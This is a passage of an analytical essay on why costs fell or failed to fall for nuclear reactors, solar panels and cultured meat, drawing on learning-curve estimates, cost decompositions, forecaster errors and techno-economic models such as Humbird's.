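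Plants with more domestic content did cost less per kilowatt. But domestic content grew over the same years in which workers gained experience and the state standardised designs, so this correlation cannot show how much each of them contributed. Liu and colleagues also credit stable regulation, dependable electricity prices and cheap loans to state-owned companies. (Cheap loans reduce what a plant costs its owner, but they do not affect the overnight cost, which excludes interest.)

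A country can save money only once by replacing expensive imports. China built more than 50 reactors in the past 25 years, according to MIT Climate Portal, so it must have had only a handful before then, and its fleet has doubled about three times since. If costs had fallen 20% with each doubling, they would have roughly halved again, but they hardly changed. This may be partly because China adopted more advanced safety features after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Neither France nor the United States managed to keep costs flat while adding such features. Even so, the cost of Chinese reactors has not fallen with experience the way the cost of solar panels did.

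The Chinese figures also deserve some caution. Eash-Gates and colleagues noted in 2020 that independently verified cost data from China, Japan and South Korea were largely missing. Liu and colleagues warn that exchange rates and inflation distort comparisons between countries, which makes the trend within China more trustworthy than the gap between China and the West. Even the trend is somewhat unclear. Liu and colleagues write in their article that costs halved by the early 2000s and then levelled off, but in their online summary they write that costs have been declining since 2000.

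They have corrected one of their French figures. Their chart showed Flamanville 3 at $4 per watt, the lowest estimate then available, but the published version omitted the "more than" sign that should have preceded it. France's Court of Auditors has since put the cost above $10 per watt. The correction increases the contrast with China.

### Whether the increase was inevitable

Roger Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026), argues that American costs rose because of policy. His evidence is that some countries avoided the American increase. Most of his data come from a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. It covers almost 60% of the plants built worldwide between 1950 and 2015, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, and it disputes the idea of negative learning. (The institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, favours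 nuclear power.) Pielke gives these overnight costs, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt:

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 1,000 (1960s) | up to nearly 11,000 (finished after the 1979 accident) |
| Japan | 1,300–2,400 (most of those begun by the late 1970s) | 2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | about 3,500 (begun in 1972) | 1,762–2,061 (begun 2008–2013) |
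| China | about 5,180 (begun in 1987) | about 1,300 (the newest) |

The Chinese row shows a 75% fall, more than the halving that Liu and colleagues report, although Pielke uses their data. He compares one early plant, built with imported French technology, with the newest ones.

Pielke attributes the rise in American costs mainly to rules that changed during construction. The number of federal guides to acceptable design and building practice grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied them to plants already under construction, and crews sometimes had to tear out finished work. Reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and later finished had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. A jump this large is hard to explain without regulation. But American costs were already rising before the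 accident, and the later plants also differed from the earlier ones in ways other than regulation.

He also cites the finding that indirect costs caused 72% of the American increase, and links those costs to regulatory reviews and design changes that the regulator demanded. Eash-Gates and colleagues are more cautious about that link. They count payroll taxes and temporary buildings among the indirect costs, and found plenty of waste that had little to do with safety. In one survey, workers at six plants attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools.

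Japan fits Pielke's argument less well than South Korea does. Its first two reactors were imported demonstration units that cost more than the top of the range in the table. Costs then fell sharply as the country moved to larger and increasingly domestic designs, but from the 1980s they rose again and became erratic, as Pielke acknowledges. South Korea also began with an imported reactor, then froze a standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly. Its costs fell by about half over 25 years, then rose slightly when it moved to a larger model. In all three Asian countries, costs fell a long way from the high cost of the first imported reactors, then levelled off or rose.

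Pielke is right that a tenfold increase was avoidable, because other countries avoided it with similar reactors. Grubler's narrower claim, that repetition saves little when workers assemble a huge, safety-critical machine on site, also seems right. Costs can hold steady when there is a single buyer, a fixed design, steady orders and rules that don't change during construction, but they can multiply when those conditions are missing. Kokotajlod was therefore partly right to call the obstacle political. Still, a technology that needs this much coordination just to keep its costs level is harder to scale up than one like solar panels, which became cheap without one national buyer coordinating every factory.

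The conditions for low costs are also complements. A country has to develop them before its reactors become cheap, and it can later lose them. A forecaster in 1965 could have known everything about reactor physics and still failed to predict the rise in American costs, because it depended on how utilities, manufacturers and regulators would behave over the next twenty years.

### Vogtle and the reactors planned since

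The two newest American reactors, AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were built without those conditions. They came into service in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost about $35 billion in total, compared with an initial estimate of $14 billion. That is around $15,000 per kilowatt, according to MIT Climate Portal. Pielke puts the overnight cost, which excludes interest, at about $10,800 per kilowatt. In 2010 dollars that is $7,730, less than the overnight cost of the most expensive American plants of the 1980s. The only other American project of the period, VC Summer in South Carolina, was abandoned in 2017 after its owners had spent $9 billion.

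Buongiorno blames the rising costs on a rush to start building before the detailed design was complete, which commercial pressure and expiring government incentives encouraged. Work then had to stop while the regulator reviewed each design change. Pielke, drawing on a US Department of Energy report, adds that 40–80% of some components failed their tests, prefabricated modules arrived late and incomplete, and few workers had experience after a thirty-year gap in construction. Buongiorno says Chinese builders have made American designs faster and more cheaply than Americans have, so the reactor design was probably not the main problem.

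The second Vogtle reactor cost less than the first, which Pielke takes as a sign that a series of ten would bring much steeper savings. That may be right, but many first-time mistakes need correcting only once, and the four older American designs became more expensive as utilities repeated them.

The United States now aims to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050, and in early 2026 it was arranging deals and loans for a fleet of AP1000s. France plans six new large reactors by 2035, with an option for eight more, according to ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025). China has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022 and has more than 30 under construction. Of the three countries, only China already has the steady orders and experienced crews that low costs seem to depend on.

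Small modular reactors are meant to reduce the work done on construction sites. Manufacturers would make large sections in factories and ship them for assembly, which would give them more units to learn from. As of March 2026, China and Russia had built one each, and work had recently begun in Canada on the first commercial-scale unit in North America. Buongiorno compares them to jet engines or large trucks rather than solar panels, because they have so many moving parts and controls. Smaller reactors spread fixed costs, such as security staff, over less electricity. Buongiorno expects microreactors, which have about 1% of the output of a normal plant, to be too expensive for the grid and useful mainly at places like mines.

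The AP1000 is a partial test of factory production, because its builders used prefabricated modules for two of its main structures. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that productivity was still no higher than in earlier decades. Workers had to weld the modules together and fit the pipes and cables on site, and the modules needed extra quality checks.

The number of small reactors needed to match the cost of large ones depends heavily on the learning rate. Suppose the first small reactor costs 50% more per kilowatt than a large reactor. At a learning rate of 10%, the top of the published range, manufacturers would match the large reactor's cost per kilowatt after building about 15 reactors of the same design. At 5%, they would need to build about 240.

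## How solar panels became cheap

Makers of small reactors will have to sell expensive early units before experience can make later ones cheaper. Makers of solar panels had the same problem for about fifty years and started from a much worse price. According to *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019), people still saw solar power as "an intriguing novelty" for niche uses as late as 2002. The technology was then 48 years old, and an observer could reasonably have classed it with Concorde.

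### Who bought the expensive panels

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. A cell is a thin slice of silicon (a wafer) that turns light into electricity, and a panel, or module, is a set of cells wired together behind glass. By 1976 a module cost $106 per watt of output in full sun, adjusted for inflation. According to the chart *Solar pv prices vs cumulative capacity*, that was 94% less than in 1956, so the 1956 price must have been nearly $1,800 a watt. At that price, enough panels to light one 60-watt bulb would have cost over $100,000. Bistline's review of *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* puts the cost of electricity from the first commercial use, in 1957, at $300,000 a megawatt-hour.

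At first, satellites were almost the only market for solar panels, according to the think tank MacroPolo. A satellite can't connect to the grid, and its owner is already paying for a rocket, so the high price of panels matters less. In the 1970s, people began using panels on the ground where a power line would have cost even more, such as at lighthouses, remote railway crossings and clinics that had to keep vaccines cold. According to e-mc2.gr's *What Drove Solar PV Price Reductions?*, Japanese companies such as Sharp made tiny cells for calculators and larger panels to power lights on offshore oil platforms.

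Nemet, who interviewed 75 people in 18 countries, describes what followed as a relay between governments. The United States paid for research and bought panels in the 1970s, then lost interest in the 1980s. In 1994 Japan began the first large subsidy for rooftop panels, a rebate that shrank on a schedule. In 2000 Germany passed a feed-in tariff, a law that guarantees producers of solar electricity a high, fixed price. The tariff quadrupled the market. German firms also developed machines to automate panel production. Chinese entrepreneurs, nearly all of whom had trained in Australia, then built much larger factories and sold the panels to Germany. Nemet (2019), in slides for a talk at Princeton, adds that Chinese firms received tens of billions of dollars in cheap loans in 2009 and 2010. China introduced its own feed-in tariff in 2011 and has been the largest market since 2013.

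Each new group of customers was larger than the last and willing to pay less. The industry could grow this way partly because panels work at any size. The largest installations are a billion times bigger than the smallest, according to *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, so people who bought solar calculators could help fund an industry that would later build power stations. Although interviews can't establish that every step was necessary, they do explain how panels kept finding buyers while they were far too expensive for the grid.

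### The learning rate

ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's annual technology roadmap, gives a module price of $0.09 a watt at the end of 2025, by which time manufacturers had shipped 3,178 gigawatts in total. In 1976 the world had only 0.3 megawatts of panels, at $106 a watt. Those two points are enough to estimate the learning rate:

- Total production grew by a factor of about 10.6 million, or 23.3 doublings.
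- The price fell by a factor of about 1,180, or 10.2 halvings.
- The exponent b is therefore 10.2/23.3, or about 0.437, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.437), or 26%.

ITRPV also gets 26% when it fits a line through every year since 1976. Doubling the 1976 total would raise the learning rate only to 27%. Estimates of current installed capacity range from 2,393 gigawatts (measured as alternating current) to 2,953 gigawatts (Jäger-Waldau, 2026), but even the lowest is less than half a doubling below ITRPV's figure for shipments.

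Our World in Data gives a learning rate of only 20%, the usual estimate in studies from the early 2000s. Even a small difference in the rate compounds over 23 doublings, and a rate of 20% would have brought the price down to about 58 cents a watt, more than six times the actual price. A forecaster who knew the shape of the curve and had a good estimate of its slope could still have been badly wrong about the price.

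Part of the recent fall in prices came from lower profits rather than lower costs. Module prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese firms had built too many factories, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026). Some firms sold modules for less than they cost to make. At the end of 2025 the world's factories could produce about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year, twice what they shipped. But overcapacity exaggerates the latest price drop much more than the long-run trend. If the sustainable price were 15 cents a watt, the learning rate since 1976 would still be about 24.5%.

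### What made the panels cheaper

An experience curve does not explain why costs fell. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, looked for the causes by writing down what a module costs to make and checking which parts had changed. They worked with production costs rather than prices, in 2015 dollars, and found that the cost per watt fell from $29.07 in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. Their equation for that cost is:

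C = α/(σ·A·η·y) · [A·v·ρ·p + c·A + p₀·(K/K₀)^(−b)]

The bracket adds up the cost of making one wafer's share of a module. The first term is the cost of silicon, which is the wafer area A times the thickness of silicon used, including waste (v), times silicon's density ρ and price p. The second is the cost of other materials, such as glass and silver paste, at c per unit of area. The third is the cost of labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, which falls per wafer as the factory's annual output K grows relative to a reference size K₀. The b in this term, set at 0.27, describes savings from factory size and is not the exponent of the experience curve. The fraction outside the bracket converts the total into a cost per watt, using the strength of sunlight σ, the module's efficiency η, the share of units that are not faulty y, and the share of the module's area that the cells cover α.

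Because everything improved at once, the savings overlap. A more efficient module saves less money if silicon has already become cheap. To divide the credit, Kavlak and colleagues take an average of each of the three cost terms over the period, (C₂ − C₁)/(ln C₂ − ln C₁), and multiply it by the logarithm of the change in the variable. Between 1980 and 2001 these averages add up to about $12.30 a watt, and efficiency rose from 8% to 13%. Efficiency therefore saved about 12.3 × ln(13/8), or $6 of the $25 by which the cost fell. The same method gives these shares for every cause:

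| Cause of the fall in cost | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer faulty units | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

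The last column mostly reflects the years before 2001, when $25 of the $28 fall in cost occurred. But the cost also fell by nearly three-quarters between 2001 and 2012, and larger factories contributed most to that. A typical factory made 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012.

Kavlak and colleagues then sorted these changes by the kind of activity behind them. They attribute 59% of the fall in cost since 1980 to public and private research, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning by doing, or small improvements from repeating routine work. So a learning rate mostly reflects things other than what workers learn on the factory floor. The sorting required some judgement. For instance, the researchers credited all the gains from larger wafers and lower silicon use to research, though they acknowledge that routine practice may have helped. An earlier study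 by Nemet attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8% in Kavlak and colleagues' study, partly because Nemet assumed that nearly every cost depended on factory size.

Solar firms also got some improvements from the computer-chip industry. Until the mid-2000s they mainly used silicon that chip makers had rejected, and they borrowed the chip makers' methods of growing and slicing crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry account for at most 23% of the fall in cost.

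### Whether production caused the fall

It is tempting to read an experience curve as proof that making more panels made them cheaper. The same curve can appear when production has no effect on cost at all. Suppose that outside research lowers cost at a steady rate m, so that C is proportional to e^(−mt), while total production x grows at a steady rate g for unrelated reasons, in proportion to e^(gt). Eliminating time gives

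C ∝ x^(−m/g)

which is an experience curve with b = m/g. From 1976 to 2025 solar prices fell by about 13% a year and total production grew by about 39% a year. Those rates (m = 0.144 and g = 0.330) give the same exponent of 0.437, so the long-run averages cannot separate the two explanations. Causation can also run the other way, since cheaper panels attract more buyers.

Better evidence comes from times when demand rose for some other reason. Germany's tariff is the best example, because a political decision enlarged the market while panels were still expensive. At first, silicon ran short. Solar firms' demand for it overtook chip makers' around 2006, and its price spiked. Silicon producers then expanded, panel makers built factories many times larger than before, and costs fell steeply. That sequence is hard to explain if cost depended only on the passage of time.

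Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to enlarge the market caused about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. They add the contributions of economies of scale, learning by doing and half of all research, assuming that private firms did half the research and did it because the market was growing. If private research had no effect, the share would be roughly a third. Even a third may be too high, because they attribute all the economies of scale to policy, and makers of calculators and offshore platforms would have bought some panels without subsidies.

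The case that production lowered costs is weaker for the years before 2001. The market was tiny, yet the cost fell sevenfold, mostly through research. Producing more is also not enough by itself to lower costs, as the American nuclear industry found. Most likely, research caused most of the early fall in cost, and large-scale production, which governments had started by paying for it, caused much of the later fall. Forecasters need to know the cause because if time and research lower costs, buyers can wait, but if production does, somebody has to keep buying at a loss.

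### What the forecasters missed

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected in 2000 that the world would have 18 gigawatts of solar panels by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. By 2021 the industry had installed about 135 gigawatts in a single year, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. That is more than seven times the total the agency had projected for 2020.

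The agency repeatedly made the same kind of error. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart of one of the IEA's main scenarios, made by the researcher Auke Hoekstra. Every year the agency raised its starting point to match what had been built, then assumed that annual installations would stay near that level. RenewEconomy (2016) reported that critics had calculated that the agency's 2016 forecast implied solar installations would peak that year. A later review of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022, covered by pv magazine, found that the agency had been largely right about total energy demand but had greatly underestimated solar power.

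Assuming that annual installations stay flat also leads to higher price forecasts. Suppose the world has 100 gigawatts of solar panels and adds 30 in the first year. If it adds 30 every year, the total quadruples in ten years, and at a learning rate of 26% the price falls to 55% of its initial level. If the total grows by 30% a year, it increases nearly fourteenfold and the price falls to 32%. A modeller who underestimates growth will therefore underestimate the fall in price, and the higher forecast price will make the low growth look reasonable.

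The IEA says that its scenarios are not forecasts. One critic in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) thought this reply would excuse any error. The defence has some merit, because a scenario based on existing policies deliberately leaves out future ones, such as the next German tariff, and most panel sales depended on policy. But commercial forecasters, who were trying to predict what would happen, also guessed too low. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, but manufacturers shipped 703 gigawatts in 2024.

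Prices fell faster than expected too. In 2010, the Swiss utility Axpo estimated that solar electricity would cost 30 to 42 Swiss centimes a kilowatt-hour in 2030, according to *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016). By 2025, new large plants in Germany, which is no sunnier than Switzerland, were already producing it for about 6.5 US cents.

The IEA's forecasts have since become much more accurate. In October 2025 it expected nearly 600 gigawatts of new solar capacity that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). ITRPV counts 668 gigawatts and IRENA counts 511, and the two differ partly because they measure capacity differently.

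### What has not become as cheap

Dardour and colleagues report that the full cost of building a large solar plant fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, from $5,399 to $667 a kilowatt. In the countries they examined, panels and inverters (which convert the panels' current into the kind the grid uses) now make up only about 35% of the cost. The rest includes frames, cables, labour, permits and grid connections.

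These other costs have also fallen, but more slowly. Modules and inverters accounted for 60% of the fall in plant costs between 2010 and 2024, according to pv magazine (2025). Combined with the 35% share, this implies that modules and inverters became about 92% cheaper and everything else about 80% cheaper. These estimates are rough because the 35% is an average over selected countries.

The cost of building a solar plant also varies between countries far more than panel technology does. In 2025 a large plant cost $533 a kilowatt in China and $1,180 in the United States, where tariffs and supply problems raised the cost by 9% in a year. In Germany the cost rose by 40%, to $850, even as modules got cheaper. According to PV Tech's *IRENA* (2025), slow permits, queues for grid connections and other non-module costs made solar electricity more expensive in the United States and the European Union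 in 2024.

Solar electricity costs more at sites that get less sun. New plants in 2025 produced on average 16.5% of what they would if they ran at full power all the time, down from 17.4% in 2024. Dardour and colleagues say that building in less sunny regions has been offsetting technical improvements. Less sunny sites and more expensive finance kept the average cost of solar electricity at $44 a megawatt-hour in 2025, although plants had become 6% cheaper to build. More efficient panels reduce the cost because they get more power from the same land, frames and labour. According to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), the efficiency of commercial modules has risen from about 17% to just under 25% in ten years.

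The panels themselves may be approaching their minimum cost. Materials other than silicon made up 32% of a module's cost in 1980 and 51% in 2012, because other costs had fallen faster. Silver is now a particular problem, and its rising price helped push up cell prices in early 2026. IRENA expects the cost of building solar plants to fall by about another 40% by 2035, which is about half the percentage by which it has fallen since 2010.

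Storage, which sceptics of solar power used to worry about most because panels produce nothing at night, has also become much cheaper. A large battery that can run for four hours cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, some 95% less than in 2010, and developers paired about a quarter of new large solar plants with batteries. At very sunny sites, solar plants with enough batteries to supply steady power around the clock produced electricity for $54 to $82 a megawatt-hour in 2025, compared with more than $100 in 2020, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). Electricity from new coal plants in China cost $70 to $85 a megawatt-hour. The solar figures assume 95% reliability, so a grid that relied on such plants would still need another source for the remaining 5%.

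## Why cultured meat is still scarce

Producers grow cultured meat from animal cells in tanks instead of raising and slaughtering animals. Linch listed it among the technologies that forum readers expected to become cheap once somebody had made them. A Dutch laboratory made a cultured burger in 2013, but cultured meat is still rare. Satellite operators bought early solar panels because they had no cheaper option, but cultured meat has had to compete from the start with ordinary meat, which costs around $2 a kilogram in bulk.

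### From the first burger to the forecasts

The Unjournal, a group that organises public reviews of research, describes how cultured meat is made. Workers take cells from a live or slaughtered animal and freeze them in vials. Ordinary muscle cells stop dividing after about 50 doublings, so large-scale production needs an immortal line, whose cells keep dividing because of a chance mutation or deliberate editing. To make a batch, workers thaw a vial and move the cells through a series of vessels, each about ten times larger than the last. The final vessel is a bioreactor, a tank with a stirrer and a device that bubbles in oxygen. The cells grow in a medium of water, sugar, amino acids (the building blocks of protein), vitamins, salts and growth factors, which are proteins that signal cells to divide. A centrifuge or filter then separates the cells from the liquid, leaving a paste like very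 finely ground meat. A steak would need a further stage, in which cells mature on an edible scaffold, and most companies have put that off.

Mark Post of Maastricht University presented the first cultured-meat burger in 2013. It took two years and cost €250,000, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry*, and much of the money came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Start-ups followed around the world. The think tank RethinkX predicted "the deepest, fastest, most consequential disruption in food and agricultural production" since people first domesticated plants and animals.

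The €250,000 paid for an experiment, including months of scientists' wages. In 2015 Post projected that cultured meat could cost $65 a kilogram, which observers converted to $11 a burger. Some investors concluded that the cost had fallen by five orders of magnitude in two years, although the 2015 figure was a projection with no published calculations. Companies then announced falling costs. *Entomoculture* (Ashizawa, Rubio and colleagues, 2022) lists claims of $1,080 a kilogram for Upside Foods' beef in 2018 and $17 for Future Meat's chicken in 2022.

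Analysts could not check these claims with an experience curve, which requires a record of past production, because cultured meat had almost none. Engineers can instead use techno-economic analysis, in which they design a full-size plant on paper, calculate the material, energy and equipment needed per kilogram, and add up the costs. Humbird (2020) did this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Scale-Up Economics for Cultured Meat*, and *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat* (Humbird, 2021) is the shorter journal version.

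David Humbird, a process engineer who has worked on biofuels, claims that a responsible analysis might be wrong by a factor of two but not by a factor of ten, if its assumptions hold. Transistors shrank from about 10 micrometres to 10 nanometres, so a chip could hold a million times as many. Living cells already run at 30–80% of the efficiency that thermodynamics allows, so biology offers no comparable gain.

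### What limits the cells

Humbird first modeled the cost of producing baker's yeast, which industry already grows in bulk. He estimated $1.89 per kilogram of dry yeast, and wholesale prices are $2.20 to $2.80, so the method can reproduce a real price. The estimate is $0.57 per kilogram if the weight includes the water in the cells.

He then applied three limits of animal cells to the yeast plant. The cells doubled every 24 hours instead of every 3.5, the largest tank held 20 cubic metres instead of 200, and the cells could take up only a sixth as much oxygen per litre. A plant costing the same $70 million then made 1,700 tonnes a year instead of 17,300, and the cost rose to $3.87 a kilogram.

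The limits on tank size and oxygen come mostly from the cells' fragility. Animal cells lack the rigid wall that yeast has, so hard stirring and bursting bubbles damage them. Operators can stir microbes with about 5,000 watts per cubic metre but animal cells with only about 100. Gentle stirring dissolves less oxygen and leaves a large tank poorly mixed. Nobody currently grows animal cells in tanks larger than 25 cubic metres.

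The yeast exercise also leaves out the problem of waste products. An animal's kidneys and lungs remove ammonia and carbon dioxide, but in a tank these wastes build up until they slow growth. Humbird calculated that ordinary cells would reach the ammonia limit after two doublings, at only 7 grams of cells per litre. No plant could pay for itself at that density, so he assumed engineers would develop a cell line that gives off about 94% less ammonia and reaches 110 grams per litre. In tanks above 20 cubic metres, carbon dioxide then becomes the limit, and bubbling more gas through the tank to remove it may kill the cells.

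The tank must also stay sterile. Some bacteria double every 20 minutes, so a stray one could double 72 times in the day it takes an animal cell to double once. Humbird's plant therefore needs clean rooms, which account for a quarter of its direct construction cost.

### From $3.87 to $37

Yeast can make its own amino acids from sugar and ammonia, but animal cells need somebody to supply most of them. Many are not on sale in the necessary purity and quantity, so Humbird estimated their future prices from the prices of amino acids that companies already sell in different volumes:

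P = 10^3.65 · V^(−0.563)

Here P is the price in dollars per kilogram and V is the volume in tonnes a year. The price is 32% lower for each doubling of V. Unlike an experience curve, this relationship compares different products at one time and uses annual rather than total production. For growth factors, the price is 45% lower for each doubling. Growth factors remain very expensive by weight, but the cells need so little of them that they add only about $3 to the cost of a kilogram of meat.

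The amino acid prices assume an industry making 100,000 tonnes of cells a year, enough for ten million people to eat 10 kilograms each. Humbird modelled two kinds of plant. In a fed-batch plant, workers fill a tank, add nutrients as the cells grow and then harvest everything. In a perfusion plant, fresh medium flows through continuously while a filter holds the cells back. Perfusion washes out the waste and allows 195 grams of cells per litre, but the filters can serve only small tanks, so the plant needs 96 tanks of 2 cubic metres instead of 24 tanks of 20. Grouping the costs in Humbird's two versions, in dollars per kilogram of wet cells, gives:

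| | Ordinary yeast | Yeast under animal-cell limits | Animal cells, fed-batch | Animal cells, perfusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrients | 0.23 | 0.28 | 22 | 21 |
| Plant, including maintenance and insurance | 0.25 | 2.51 | 12 | 23 |
| Labour, utilities and consumables | 0.09 | 1.08 | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | **0.57** | **3.87** | **37** | **51** |

(The perfusion column adds up to 52 because of rounding.) Nutrients account for about $22 of the $33 difference between the constrained yeast and the fed-batch cells, and the more expensive plant for most of the rest.

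Nutrients are also the cost that scale could reduce. If the industry grew to 100 million tonnes a year, nearly a third of the world's meat, their cost would almost disappear and the total would fall to about $16, the floor in Humbird's model. A smaller industry might achieve part of that saving with hydrolysate, a mixture of amino acids that enzymes release from soybean meal. At $2 a kilogram, hydrolysate would bring the fed-batch cost down to $22, though nobody had yet made one that could completely replace the purified amino acids.

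Humbird set $25 a kilogram as the most the cells could cost if cultured meat was to become an occasional food for millions of people. At that cost, after processing, distribution and profit, mince or nuggets made from the cells would sell in a supermarket for at least $50 a kilogram, the price of a premium cut.

### The forecast of $5.66

A February 2021 study by CE Delft, a Dutch research consultancy, reached a very different result. It suggested that cultured meat could cost $5.66 a kilogram by 2030, making it competitive with several kinds of ordinary meat, according to Just Food's *cell based meat could be cost competitive by 2030*. The Good Food Institute (GFI), a non-profit that promotes alternatives to meat, commissioned the study. Ashizawa and colleagues point out that nobody can reproduce it because it relies on companies' confidential data.

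The original calculation started at $149. Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard (2021), in *TEA of cultivated meat*, published a corrected version that November, in which the cost falls in these steps:

- $150, if producers use medium sparingly and pay the lowest current prices
- $116, if growth factors become 1,000 times cheaper
- $18, if albumin and similar proteins become 100 times cheaper and the cells need a fifth as much
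- $8.04, if investors accept getting their money back over 30 years instead of four
- $7.16, if each production run is shorter
- $6.43, if the cells are larger

The starting point was already the lowest of three estimates of current costs; the others were $1,708 and $22,421. The $5.66 figure is missing from the corrected list because it required larger cells packed more densely, which Vergeer and colleagues found physically impossible under their own assumptions.

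The two models have similar construction costs relative to output. Humbird's fed-batch plant costs $328 million and makes 6,800 tonnes a year, or $48 for each kilogram of annual output. CE Delft's costs $450 million and makes 10,000 tonnes, or $45. It has no clean rooms, because CE Delft assumes that food-factory hygiene is enough, but it has far more tanks. The models differ in how they treat financing. Humbird charges about 15% of the investment each year, a common rate for food factories, which adds $7 to the cost of a kilogram. CE Delft spreads the investment over 30 years without interest, which adds $1.50. At Humbird's rate, CE Delft's total of $8.04 per kilogram would be about $13.

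Most of the remaining gap is in the nutrients. They cost $22 in Humbird's forecast, while CE Delft's includes only about $6.50 for all costs except capital, including nutrients, labour and energy. But CE Delft's medium contains soy hydrolysate (digested soy), which would reduce Humbird's total cost to $22. With similar nutrients and the same financing, the forecasts are therefore about $13 and $22, within the factor of two that Humbird considers normal for such estimates. The dispute was largely about whether cells would grow well on digested soy and whether investors would wait 30 years.

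GFI's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* argues that Humbird overestimated the cost of turning bare equipment into a working plant. In his model the plant costs 6.6 times as much as the equipment, while experts GFI consulted suggested three to five times. A factor of four would save about $5 a kilogram, which is not enough to bring the cost from $37 to below $25.

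Some of their biological suggestions would help less. They cite a patent for cells that accumulate up to 20% less ammonia, but Humbird had already assumed a much larger improvement. They also propose adding proteins that carry oxygen, as blood does, but in his fed-batch tank, the buildup of ammonia and carbon dioxide limits the cells before a lack of oxygen does.

GFI's case is stronger on the cells. Humbird took much of his data from hamster cells, which drug companies have spent decades adapting to secrete medicines. Those companies discard the cells, so their experience is weak evidence of how well a cell line bred for bulk could grow, and a plant design can't settle that either.

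### Checking the assumptions

Amino acids were cheaper than Humbird expected. In December 2025 GFI published supplier prices that were two to ten times lower than his, according to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026), which was drafted with help from AI. GFI has an interest in the result, but suppliers' quotes are better evidence than Humbird's estimate, which came from a curve fitted to other products. Using these prices in his fed-batch model would lower the total cost from $37 to between $20 and $28.

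Equipment may be cheaper too. According to an industry report, the Australian company Vow built a 20,000-litre bioreactor for well under $1 million, compared with Humbird's figure of $1.5 million. The report also claims that companies are making cells for $10 to $15 a kilogram. However, it comes from a venture capital firm that invests in cultured meat, and The Unjournal notes that nobody has independently verified its figures.

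The evidence on density and sterility is less encouraging. The investors' report claims 60 to 90 grams of cells per litre, below the 110 that Humbird assumed. At 75 grams per litre, a medium costing $1 a litre adds $13 to each kilogram of meat. In a 2024 survey, companies lost 11.2% of their batches to contamination, and 19.5% at commercial scale. The rate in commercial drug manufacturing is about 3.2%. Losing a fifth of batches raises the cost of the rest by up to a quarter and casts doubt on CE Delft's plan to do without clean rooms.

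The most optimistic detailed study since then came from the company Believer Meats. Pasitka and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2024 that continuous production could make chicken for $6.20 a pound, or about $13.70 a kilogram. A review in the same journal that year concluded that cultured meat made with current technology was unlikely to compete with ordinary meat.

In May 2026 The Unjournal brought together 24 researchers, company staff and others to discuss these studies. The Unjournal's *Beliefs Elicitation Responses* (2026) lists eight people's estimates of the average cost of producing cultured chicken cells in 2036: $1, $8, $10, $20, $25, $50, $60 and $100 a kilogram. The median is $22.50, but the group is small and largely drawn from the field, and one participant said his $10 was based mostly on "vibes". Elliot Swartz and Claire Bomkamp, who had helped write GFI's reply to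 Humbird, gave $25 and $60, neither far from the $37 they had criticised.

The $8 estimate came from Andrew Stout, a cultured meat researcher. He assumed that medium costs $0.50 a litre and that workers harvest half the tank every day, but his formula counts the whole tank as harvested each day. On his assumptions, a litre of medium yields 67.5 grams of cells, so the medium costs about $7.40 per kilogram of cells rather than $3.80. Doubling that to cover equipment and processing, as he did, gives about $15.

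The participants disagreed about hydrolysates. Aleksandra Fuchs, a bioprocess engineer who works on them, expected medium to cost $1 per kilogram of cells. Swartz thought hydrolysates were unlikely to replace purified amino acids fully. Variation in quality between batches also remains a problem. CE Delft's other large assumption, that investors would be patient, has held up less well.

### What the industry has produced

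Private investment in cultured meat fell from $1.5 billion in 2021 to around $75 million in 2025, according to GFI figures reported in FoodIngredientsFirst's *A very good time to invest* (2026). Investment in all alternative proteins, which include plant-based meat, also fell, from more than $5 billion to $881 million. Cultured meat's 95% drop was steeper than the sector's drop of about 82%, so the wider decline doesn't fully explain it.

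Two prominent companies, Believer Meats and the Dutch start-up Meatable, closed within days of each other in late 2025. Believer Meats had built the world's largest cultured meat factory, according to The Week. The Unjournal cautions that a company can fail from lack of funding or bad timing even if its cost study was sound.

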